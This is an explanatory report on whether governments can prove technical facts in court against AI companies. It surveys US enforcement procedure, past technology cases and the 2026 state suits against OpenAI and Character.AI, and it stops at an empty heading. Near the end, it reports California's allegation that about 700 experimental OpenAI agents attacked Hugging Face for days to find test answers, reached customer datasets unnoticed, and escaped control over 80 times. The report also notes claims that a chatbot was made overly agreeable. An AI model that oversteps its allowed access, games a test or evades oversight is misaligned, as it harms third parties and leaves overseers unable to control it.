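# Can governments win technically complex AI cases in court?

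## How a government takes an AI company to court

A government that believes an AI company has broken the law can sue it and leave the decision to a judge or jury. Where a legislature has given a regulator the power, the regulator can instead investigate, reach its own decision and issue an order or a fine, which the company can challenge in court. In either case, lawyers from outside the company end up trying to show how its software behaves, usually to a judge with no technical training.

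In the United States, government lawsuits against AI companies have come mostly from state attorneys general (AGs), the chief legal officers of the states, who can sue on the public's behalf. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by April 2026, according to *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026), an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis. AGs therefore rely mostly on older consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Florida sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on those grounds and others in June 2026, and eight more states sued the company in October, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

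### Suing first or deciding first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, can use either route. After an investigation, its commissioners need only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, which is a low bar. The FTC can then go straight to a federal court and ask for an order stopping the conduct (FTC, 2025), or it can file a complaint inside the agency. In that case, FTC staff argue before an administrative law judge (a hearing officer within the agency). Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can go to a federal appeals court only after the Commission's final decision.

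The routes differ in who finds the facts. In a lawsuit, the judge or jury decides them from the evidence. When a regulator has already made a decision, the court conducts a judicial review, asking whether the decision was lawful and adequately supported, and usually gives the regulator some latitude on the facts. This should suit a government with a technical case, because specialists at the agency assess the technical evidence and the judge checks their work. European regulators largely operate this way.

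The US Constitution limits how federal agencies can impose fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in such cases. In June 2026 the Court upheld fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued to phone carriers for failing to protect customers' location data, but only because, as Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the fines are not binding. A carrier that declines to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues it and wins before a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight. A carrier that pays can instead go to an appeals court, where judges defer to the agency on the facts. AT&T had paid its fine of roughly $57 million and appealed.

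An American AI regulator with a similar power to fine might therefore have to prove its case twice, and a company with a good technical defence would have strong reason to insist on a jury trial.

### Penalties, injunctions and the burden of proof

A civil penalty is money a company pays the government as punishment, rather than as compensation for people it has hurt. Statutes often set a maximum for each violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

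Cases take years, so a government can also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case is pending. Judges are wary of these orders and commonly warn that they are extraordinary, as in a Vermont Judiciary ruling in a private suit over software updates. Courts typically consider whether the government will probably win, whether harm that money can't repair will happen in the meantime, how the order would burden each side, and where the public interest lies. Some courts relax the harm requirement when a statute expressly lets the government seek an injunction.

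In September 2026, Florida asked for a preliminary injunction (a "temporary injunction" in its courts) against OpenAI. The state wants the company to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Its lawyers relied heavily on incidents that OpenAI itself had disclosed and on its executives' public calls for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling.

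For a final judgment, the government carries the burden of proof. In most civil cases it must show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. A state can meet this standard without showing that a chatbot gives dangerous answers more than half the time. If it claims that the chatbot does so once in ten thousand conversations, it has to show that this claim is probably right. Certain claims, such as fraud in some states, require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard.

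Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in civil cases, and they can seek prison sentences for individuals. Many regulators can't prosecute at all. The FTC, for example, can only refer a criminal case to the Justice Department, according to *Federal Trade Commission*, an overview by the law firm Dynamis LLP. When the Florida Attorney General's Office announced its civil suit, it said that state prosecutors were conducting a separate criminal investigation. They had opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

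### From investigation to appeal

Most civil enforcement cases start with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers that a government can make before suing anyone. The FTC's version for consumer cases, the civil investigative demand, can also require a company to write reports. Crowell's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes such a demand, which Texas's AG sent to Meta in May 2026 over privacy claims about its camera glasses. At this point, the government only has to show, roughly, that it has authority to ask, that the material is relevant and that the burden is reasonable. A company can object, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC must go to court. Many cases end at this stage without becoming public, because staff drop the matter or the company settles. The agency may send a closing letter. *The Federal Trade Commission's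 Enforcement Authority and Consumer Protection Priorities* (Cole, Kraver and Nash, 2025) includes a statement that covers this practice.

The government then files a complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. It sets out facts that would amount to a violation if they were true, and the government needs no evidence yet. Some complaints are filed with a settlement, so the case ends the day it begins. Otherwise, the two sides often first dispute which court will hear the case. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on June 1 in a state court in rural Highlands County. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida had raised federal questions by citing a federal children's privacy statute, and Florida replied that it was suing only under state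 law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Morgan Lewis lists resistance to moves to federal court among the attractions of state consumer-protection statutes, along with penalties for each violation and often no need to prove that any individual lost money.

The company will then usually file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the government's alleged facts are true and decides whether they would entitle it to anything under the law. Evidence about the model doesn't matter at this stage, so the company raises its purely legal defences. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's outputs as speech. If the judge accepts such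 a defence, the government can lose without anyone having tested the chatbot, though judges often let the government rewrite its complaint and try again.

A case that isn't dismissed early goes into discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence and witnesses answer questions under oath. The government has to show that the evidence it requests is relevant to its claims and worth the effort of producing. Judges rarely end a case during discovery, except to punish a party that has hidden or destroyed evidence. Settlements are common at this stage, though, because the lawyers have now seen much of the evidence.

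Each side's expert witnesses, usually specialists it has hired, then put their opinions, data and methods in writing. In federal court, and in many state courts, the side offering an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable, and the judge can exclude the expert if it fails to. After the reports are in, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the key facts. If the judge has excluded the government's only expert on how the model behaves, the government may not have enough evidence left to get to trial.

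At trial the government must prove every element of its claim. Whether a judge or a jury decides depends on the remedy and the court. Juries commonly decide claims for penalties, while judges decide injunctions. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury ordered the company in March 2026 to pay $375 million at the statutory maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to Crowell. That works out to 75,000 violations. In August a judge separately ordered a further $567 million in relief. A trial can also end in a settlement partway through, as another Meta trial did that same month. That case, on claims that a large group of attorneys general had brought in 2023, settled for up to $18 billion.

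At the remedy stage, the government has to justify what it's asking for. To get an injunction, it has to show that the violation is likely to continue or recur and that the order fits the violation. The parties can still settle at this stage and have the court enter their terms as a consent judgment, which the court can enforce as its own order.

The loser can then appeal. Appeals judges decide questions of law afresh but generally accept factual findings unless they are plainly wrong, so a government that won at trial has to show that the trial court read the law correctly and had evidence for its findings. The appeals court can uphold the judgment, overturn it or order a new trial. It can also suspend an injunction while it considers the appeal.

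### Why AI makes the facts hard to prove

Ordinary software mostly does the same thing each time, but a language model can give two different answers to the same question. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text and, in most products, picks one partly at random. The answer also depends on the earlier conversation and on hidden instructions from the developer. So a screenshot of an appalling reply shows that the model could produce it once, under conditions that the screenshot may not record. Kentucky alleges that chatbots made by Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, sometimes advised people to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). A screenshot of one such reply would not show how often they occurred.

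Suppose a hypothetical model gives a dangerous reply to a certain kind of question once in 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous replies (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A service that answers ten million such questions a day would give about 10,000 dangerous replies. The company's lawyer could therefore accurately call the failure very rare, while the attorney general could accurately call it constant.

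The cause is no easier to identify. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can often find the line of code responsible. A language model's code is fairly short and generic, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that an automated training process adjusted. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a user got a particular reply. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns in them, but these findings fall far short of an explanation an expert would want to defend under cross-examination. A government will more likely prove cause indirectly, by running the model many times with one condition changed or by finding documents in which the developer's staff predicted the problem.

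The model may also change while the case is pending. The attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 reached trial about three years later, and AI developers now replace their main models several times in that span. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with more guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did. A jury may have to judge a product that no longer exists, using records that only the defendant has kept. The company will say, perhaps truthfully, that it has already fixed the problem.

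The company also knows far more than the people suing it. It has the conversation logs, the internal test results and the staff who built the system. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the news site Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were dealing with tens of thousands of security incidents involving their models, while the public knew of dozens. Florida cited the Axios story in its motion two days later, and it was the state's best evidence on the scale of the problem. Some states are trying to close the gap in expertise. Crowell notes that New York's AG announced an AI unit in November 2026, partly to give technical help to investigations across the office.

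### Winning, proving and changing the product

People who ask whether governments can take on AI companies in court may be asking whether a government can win a judgment, whether it can prove the technical facts, or whether winning changes what the company does. The answers to these questions can differ.

A state can win without proving much about the technology. New Mexico argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't, and a case like that can rest on what executives wrote to each other. Platformer expects the October suits against OpenAI to depend similarly on whether the company told the truth about its product. But a government might prove conclusively that a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions and still lose because a judge treats the words as protected speech or the jury thinks the user was already in crisis.

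Technical proof matters most when the government wants to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, as much of AI safety law is meant to do. Florida's request to halt model development is an early example. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The state therefore has few injured users to call as witnesses, and it has to persuade a judge about what the models are likely to do next.

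A penalty alone may do little to change a company's conduct if the company can treat it as a cost of business. Settlements sometimes do more. Levy reports that Meta's settlement required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Companies also make changes without any order, but those last only as long as the owners want to keep them. Character.AI voluntarily restricted some chatbot features for minors and later went into bankruptcy. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy case that a buyer could reverse the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

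## How governments have fared against large technology companies

Of the ten US cases in the table, five ended well for the government and five badly. Six are antitrust cases, about whether a company illegally protected a monopoly. In the SolarWinds case and the two state suits against Meta, the government mainly argued that a company had misled people. The table includes the case against General Motors, a carmaker, because it was the only one in which the government had to prove that a product went wrong more often than it should.

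| Case | Filed | Decided | Result | Turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 | Government dropped it mid-trial | A computer market that had moved on |
| US v. General Motors | August 1983 | April 1987, upheld 1988 | GM won | Engineering |
| US v. Microsoft | May 1998 | June 2001, on appeal | Government won in part | Contracts, e-mails, experts on code |
| FTC v. Qualcomm | January 2017 | August 2020, on appeal | Qualcomm won | Antitrust law |
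| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | Government won, appeals pending | Exclusive contracts, Google's own data |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | Meta won, appeal pending | Definition of the market |
| US v. Google (advertising) | January 2023 | April 2025 | Government won on two markets of three | Market shares, Google's conduct towards customers |
| SEC v. SolarWinds | October 2023 | Mostly dismissed July 2024 | SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 | Meaning of a statute |
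| States v. Meta (Oakland) | October 2023 | August 2026 | Settled for about $17 billion | No verdict |
| New Mexico v. Meta | December 2023 | March 2026 | State won $375 million | Public statements set against internal records |

### Microsoft's browser

The federal government and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mostly by shutting out Netscape's web browser. After a 76-day trial without a jury, the judge ruled for them on nearly every claim and ordered a plan to split the company in two. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the core finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, sent one claim back for reconsideration and cancelled the break-up. It also removed the trial judge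 from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters.

The government also argued that Microsoft had mixed browser and operating-system code in the same files, so that deleting Internet Explorer would cripple Windows. Microsoft's expert replied that the two couldn't be separated because the same code did both jobs. Two government experts disagreed, and one of them, the computer scientist Edward Felten, described a particular Windows file as a bundle of separate functions, some for browsing and some for the general user interface. A Microsoft document sorted the file's functions in much the same way. Microsoft hurt its own case with a software demonstration that didn't hold up under cross-examination. The appeals judges found the trial judge's view plausible on the evidence, without deciding who was right about the code.

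The government lost a related point because it didn't rebut Microsoft's technical justifications on appeal. Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser, and Microsoft gave technical reasons for this, such as a help system that needed features Netscape lacked. These reasons may have been poor, but the government had the burden of rebutting them, so Microsoft escaped liability for that part of the design.

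Judging the Java episode required much less expertise. Java was a programming language meant to work on any operating system, but Microsoft gave programmers Java tools that produced programs that ran only on Windows. A Microsoft employee wrote in an e-mail that the company should quietly increase its share and assume that people would use its tools "without ever realizing they are building win32-only java apps." Another document listed killing cross-platform Java as a goal. Microsoft offered the appeals court no competitive justification, and the court held it liable.

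Microsoft also argued that nobody had shown that Netscape or Java would have broken its monopoly if left alone. The court ruled that a government seeking an injunction doesn't have to prove what would have happened. It only has to show that the conduct could reasonably have made a significant contribution to keeping the monopoly in place. That is a forgiving test, but the judges said causation would matter more when a court chose a remedy.

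The case took three years from complaint to appeal ruling, which the judges thought quick. But more than six years had passed since the earliest conduct in dispute, and the judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry."

### Google's contracts and auctions

The search case against Google rested on contracts that both sides could read. As the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) summarises the case, Google kept its monopoly through exclusive deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. By 2021 Google was paying them $26.3 billion a year to make its search engine the default.

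The government had to prove the effect of those deals, and much of the proof came from Google's own records. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, an internal study had found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, and Judge Amit Mehta treated the study as evidence of monopoly power. A company that faced real competition would expect to lose customers if it made its product worse.

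Judge Mehta also had to explain why rivals couldn't just build a better search engine. He accepted that search engines improve by learning from what users type and click, and that rivals shut out of default placements therefore never got enough data to catch up. The government got this technical argument across to a judge with no engineering background.

Google may once have had documents more damaging than those that reached the court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is one side's account, but it cites the judge's findings that Google systematically destroyed employees' internal chats, including for years after it had a duty to preserve them, and trained staff "not to create 'bad' evidence."

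Both sides have appealed. Google filed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government says that Google leaves most of the judge's factual findings unchallenged and instead disputes how to define the market and what counts as an exclusive contract. The government is appealing the judge's refusal to ban the payments outright. In October both sides asked the court to hear argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

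The advertising case was harder to follow because it concerned software that runs an auction in the moment before a web page loads. The government and 17 states sued in January 2023 and won in April 2025 after a three-week trial without a jury, according to PPC Land's *Court rules Google monopolized digital ad tech markets* (2025). The government's economist, Robin Lee, estimated that Google had 91 per cent of the worldwide market for the software that websites use to manage their advertising space. His estimate was hard to attack because it roughly matched Google's internal data, which IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) reports had put the company's share between 84 and 90 per cent at different times over a decade.

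Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had illegally monopolised the market for advertising exchanges, where ad space is sold. Bloomberg's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* (2025) reported that she rejected the claim about a third market, the tools that advertisers use to buy display ads. In September 2026 she declined to break up the business. Google is appealing, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*, and the Justice Department has not ruled out appealing her refusal to break up the business.

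### Meta and the states

New Mexico's case against Meta is probably the most useful for anyone planning to sue a chatbot company, because the state did some of its own testing. Its agents opened accounts while posing as children, then recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law over child exploitation* describes the rest of the evidence as extensive internal correspondence and reports, and testimony from executives, engineers, former employees turned whistleblowers, psychiatric experts and local teachers.

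The jury considered whether particular statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and two other executives had misled users. It also went through a checklist of things the state accused Meta of hiding, such as how badly it enforced its ban on children under 13. It didn't have to decide how Instagram's recommendation system worked. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jurors found that Meta had made misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it would appeal.

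Meta disputed the claims and also called the investigation unethical. Snap, which New Mexico sued separately over Snapchat, raised a more technical objection in 2024. The state had alleged that Snapchat steered a decoy account towards predators. Snap replied that the investigators had sent the friend requests themselves, to accounts with plainly sexual usernames. If so, the test result reflected the investigators' choices more than the app's behavior. A state that prompts a chatbot into saying something terrible should expect the same objection.

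The larger group of states went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and settled eight days later. The suit followed 2021 newspaper reports that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the jury had heard Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testify that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying the day before the settlement, and Zuckerberg was due to follow.

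The states hadn't publicly named the penalty they wanted, but Meta had told the court that it could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible, though a company may want to avoid a penalty that large, even one it considers improbable. The settlement is for up to $17 billion over ten years (Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently adds a large award for Texas). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes it as still needing the court's approval. The settlement is a win for the states, although no jury decided whether Instagram's design harms children, or how anyone would prove it.

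### Five losses

The government lost the General Motors case on technology. In 1983 the Justice Department sued to force a recall of about 1.1 million 1980-model X-cars, a family of compact cars that included the Chevrolet Citation. It said that the rear brakes could lock too early and send the car into a spin, and that GM had known about the problem before selling the cars.

Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a wet road, so the government had to show that GM's X-cars skidded more than they should. It presented owners' accounts of accidents, test results and expert engineers. GM answered with its own tests and engineers, and with accident statistics suggesting that X-cars were no worse than similar models. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who would later hear the Microsoft case, ruled for GM, and the appeals court agreed.

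The government had an easier time with recalls in the 1970s, when it sued over parts that broke. The same appeals court held that a significant number of failures could be enough to prove a defect, even if the government couldn't identify the engineering cause. A snapped steering part is obviously a failure, but a skid could be the fault of the road, the tyres or the driver, so the government needs to compare the car with others. A chatbot's bad answer is often more like the skid, because every chatbot gives some bad answers and the company will want to know how many its competitors' products give.

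The case against IBM never reached a judgment. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, accusing the company of monopolising general-purpose computers. The trial started in 1975 and was still going in January 1982, when William Baxter, the new head of the department's antitrust division, dropped the case as "without merit." The industry had kept changing while the government's lawyers tried to prove their case. Smaller computers had spread through businesses, and IBM had launched its personal computer a few months earlier, so a court order about the mainframe market of the 1960s would have been of doubtful use.

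The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had a 2008 e-mail in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete," but Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

A January 2026 review by the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains why the FTC lost its case against Meta. The FTC had defined the market as "personal social networking," roughly the sharing of posts among friends and family. The judge found that while the case was pending, people had moved towards watching videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm, which put Meta in close competition with TikTok and YouTube. He also read the FTC's statute as allowing only forward-looking orders, so the agency had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of trial, not just when it bought Instagram.

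Wilson Sonsini thinks other courts may extend this reasoning to any plaintiff who wants forward-looking relief. That could hurt a state that wants an injunction over a chatbot its developer has since replaced. The FTC has appealed, and business groups were filing briefs against it in August 2026, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

The FTC won at trial against Qualcomm but lost on appeal. Qualcomm makes modem chips for phones and owns patents that phone makers need. The FTC objected that Qualcomm refused to sell chips to phone makers that hadn't bought a patent licence, and refused to license its patents to rival chipmakers. In 2019 Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC, trusting the company's internal documents over its executives' testimony. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed her ruling the next year. It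 largely accepted her account of what Qualcomm had done but disagreed that it was illegal. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals, and that the harm to phone makers fell outside the markets in the case because they were customers rather than competitors.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against SolarWinds, a software company, also failed largely on legal grounds. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' updates and used it to get into government agencies. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in October 2023. Part of its case relied on a statute requiring companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls," which the SEC read as covering cybersecurity. Judge Paul Engelmayer held in July 2024 that the phrase meant financial accounting, and dismissed most of the case.

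The judge did let the SEC continue with a claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website was false. The statement advertised good password practices and access controls, but employees had described much worse practices in internal messages. That claim could well have gone to trial, but the SEC dropped it in November 2025, after a change of administration.

### How far documents explain the wins

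Internal company documents mattered in all four cases that the government won in court, and press reports of Meta's internal research set off the investigation that ended in Oakland. But the government also had good documents in the cases it lost. The FTC had Zuckerberg's e-mail, and Judge Koh's ruling against Qualcomm drew on many internal records. These losses are a reason to doubt the view of some observers that governments should rely on company documents instead of technical proof.

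Documents are good evidence of what people in a company knew and wanted, and a deception claim may need little more. They would have helped the government much less against GM, where the judge had to decide how the cars behaved on the road. In the Meta case, Judge Boasberg had to decide who was competing with the company in 2025, and a 2008 e-mail could not show that.

Documents and technical proof also overlap, because some of the best documents recorded measurements. Google's study of worse search results was an experiment that a government could hardly have run without access to Google's search engine. Google had also measured its own market share, and Microsoft's engineers had classified the functions in the disputed file. AI developers constantly test their models and record the results, so a state might find the failure rate it needs in the defendant's files. It would still need someone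 who could explain how the company got the number and what it leaves out, especially if the company then disputes it.

Companies have noticed that their internal records can be used against them in court. Judge Brinkema criticised Google for misusing the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, and said this "may well be sanctionable." An AI company worried about lawsuits might run fewer of the tests that could embarrass it, or keep vaguer notes. Governments can partly get around this by producing their own evidence, as New Mexico did with decoy accounts, which gave it evidence that Meta couldn't delete.

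### Why the win rate says little

Governments won half the cases in the table, but that is a poor guide to how they would fare in other disputes, because most disputes settle and the ones that don't are unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained this problem in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

Suppose $100 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10 million. If both sides think the government has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the government expects to gain $80 million after costs, while the company expects to lose $100 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, so they will probably settle. If both put the chance at 10 per cent, the government expects to gain nothing after costs and will probably drop the case or take a small sum.

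In general, a trial makes financial sense only when

P(government) − P(company) > (total trial costs) ÷ (amount at stake)

where the two P's are each side's own estimate of the chance that the government wins. Here the government's estimate has to be more than 20 points higher than the company's. Gaps that large are likeliest in close cases, where a small misjudgment of the evidence changes the predicted winner. So the cases that reach judgment tend to be close ones. In Priest and Klein's simplest version the win rate drifts towards 50 per cent, whether the companies being sued are mostly guilty or mostly innocent.

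The simplest version assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, but a large technology company usually has more, because other states and private plaintiffs will copy the suit if it loses. It should therefore pay well to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, which would push the government's win rate at trial below half. Meta may have made this calculation in Oakland. Government lawyers have their own motives, including precedent, publicity and elections, and a new administration can abandon its predecessor's case.

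Win rates can still be informative. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that under plausible assumptions the selection is only partial, so a change in the law that favours plaintiffs should still lead to more wins. A record of ten cases, picked because they are well known, is much too small to show such a change. It also leaves out settlements that governments announce on the day they sue, such as Facebook's $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019.

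What counts as a win is debatable. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies. They proved illegal conduct in two of those cases, both against Google. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Experience on both sides

Marc Galanter's *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the usual starting point for asking whether big litigants have an advantage. Galanter distinguished people who go to court once, such as someone getting divorced, from "repeat players" such as insurers. A repeat player knows what to expect, employs specialists and can absorb a single defeat. It can also "play for rules" by settling cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and litigating those likely to set a favorable one.

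Governments are also repeat players, and the studies that followed Galanter found that they did rather well. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined nearly 6,000 state supreme court decisions from 1870 to 1970. Stronger parties generally did better than weaker ones, but only by about five percentage points on average, and governments did better than businesses. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan (1992) found a bigger gap in the federal appeals courts, where the federal government was the most successful kind of litigant and individuals the least. These studies cover ordinary appeals of every sort, include few defendants like Google, and also have the selection problem.

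An AI developer may have more relevant experience in court than the state attorney general suing it. The state has brought hundreds of consumer-protection cases but perhaps none about a language model, while the developer may be defending dozens of similar suits. If so, its lawyers will have seen every plaintiff's expert and can choose which ruling to appeal. States partly make up for this by suing together, as they did against Meta.

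Herbert Kritzer, a political scientist, offered a different explanation in 2003 for why governments come out ahead. They write the rules, and the judges are themselves part of government. If he is right, a government should do best under a statute written for the conduct it is suing over, and worse when it has to apply an old statute to new conduct. The SEC ran into this problem when it used a 1977 accounting provision in a case about hacking. Attorneys general suing AI companies are also using old statutes, but a ban on deceptive business practices covers much more conduct than an accounting rule.

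## What each legal claim requires the government to prove

A government can usually bring several legal claims over the same events, and its choice largely determines how much it must prove about the technology. If California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety tests, most of the trial will concern what people at the company said and knew. If it accuses OpenAI of testing carelessly, someone will have to explain to the judge how a careful company would have tested. Most of the states that sued AI developers in 2026 led with the claim that the developers had misled the public.

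### The 2026 suits

Kentucky sued first, filing in January against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws. The company pointed to its safety work, including its late-2025 decision to stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. The company's later bankruptcy would normally freeze the suit, but federal law exempts a government that is enforcing its police powers. Kentucky can therefore probably continue to judgment, though it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors.

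Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. By early December, no ruling had been reported on the state's request for a temporary injunction.

On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They also say the company made it overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas also sued OpenAI that month.

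OpenAI told the eight states that it had protections for young users that many competitors lacked, and that no system could be perfect. It also asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company," in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, is about OpenAI's laboratory more than its chatbot. It concerns AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The state alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number at about 700.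 OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents got into five customer datasets. California says that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

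### Deception

The Florida Attorney General's Office defines a deceptive act as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Other states use similar tests. Florida doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but OpenAI owes penalties only if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

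The amount of technical proof depends on which statement the government challenges. Florida objects to OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, and the evidence on that would mostly be test plans, launch dates and staff messages. It also objects to advertising that presents ChatGPT as reliable, and for that it has to prove that ChatGPT's answers are unreliable. It cites a 2025 study involving the BBC in which chatbots got around 45 per cent of questions about world events wrong in some way. OpenAI's lawyers would point out that the figure covers several companies' products and that ChatGPT has changed models since. Florida would then need a failure rate for ChatGPT itself.

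A company can also defend a boast as "puffery," praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Florida quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." That might pass as puffery, though it is closer to a testable claim than most slogans.

California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Any juror could follow that comparison, but the gap is deceptive only if OpenAI led people to think the 27 were all of them. OpenAI may also say that the two counts used different definitions, and the parties would then be arguing about the technical question of what it means to lose control of an agent.

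The state may do better to challenge OpenAI's alleged assurance that it ran these experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. If the company learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, a judge can doubt that oversight with very little knowledge of computer science.

A deception claim doesn't cover a developer that publishes a frank account of a dangerous model and then carries on, because the developer has deceived nobody. Even if a state wins, the developer might be able to comply by changing only what it tells people.

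### Unfairness and design defect

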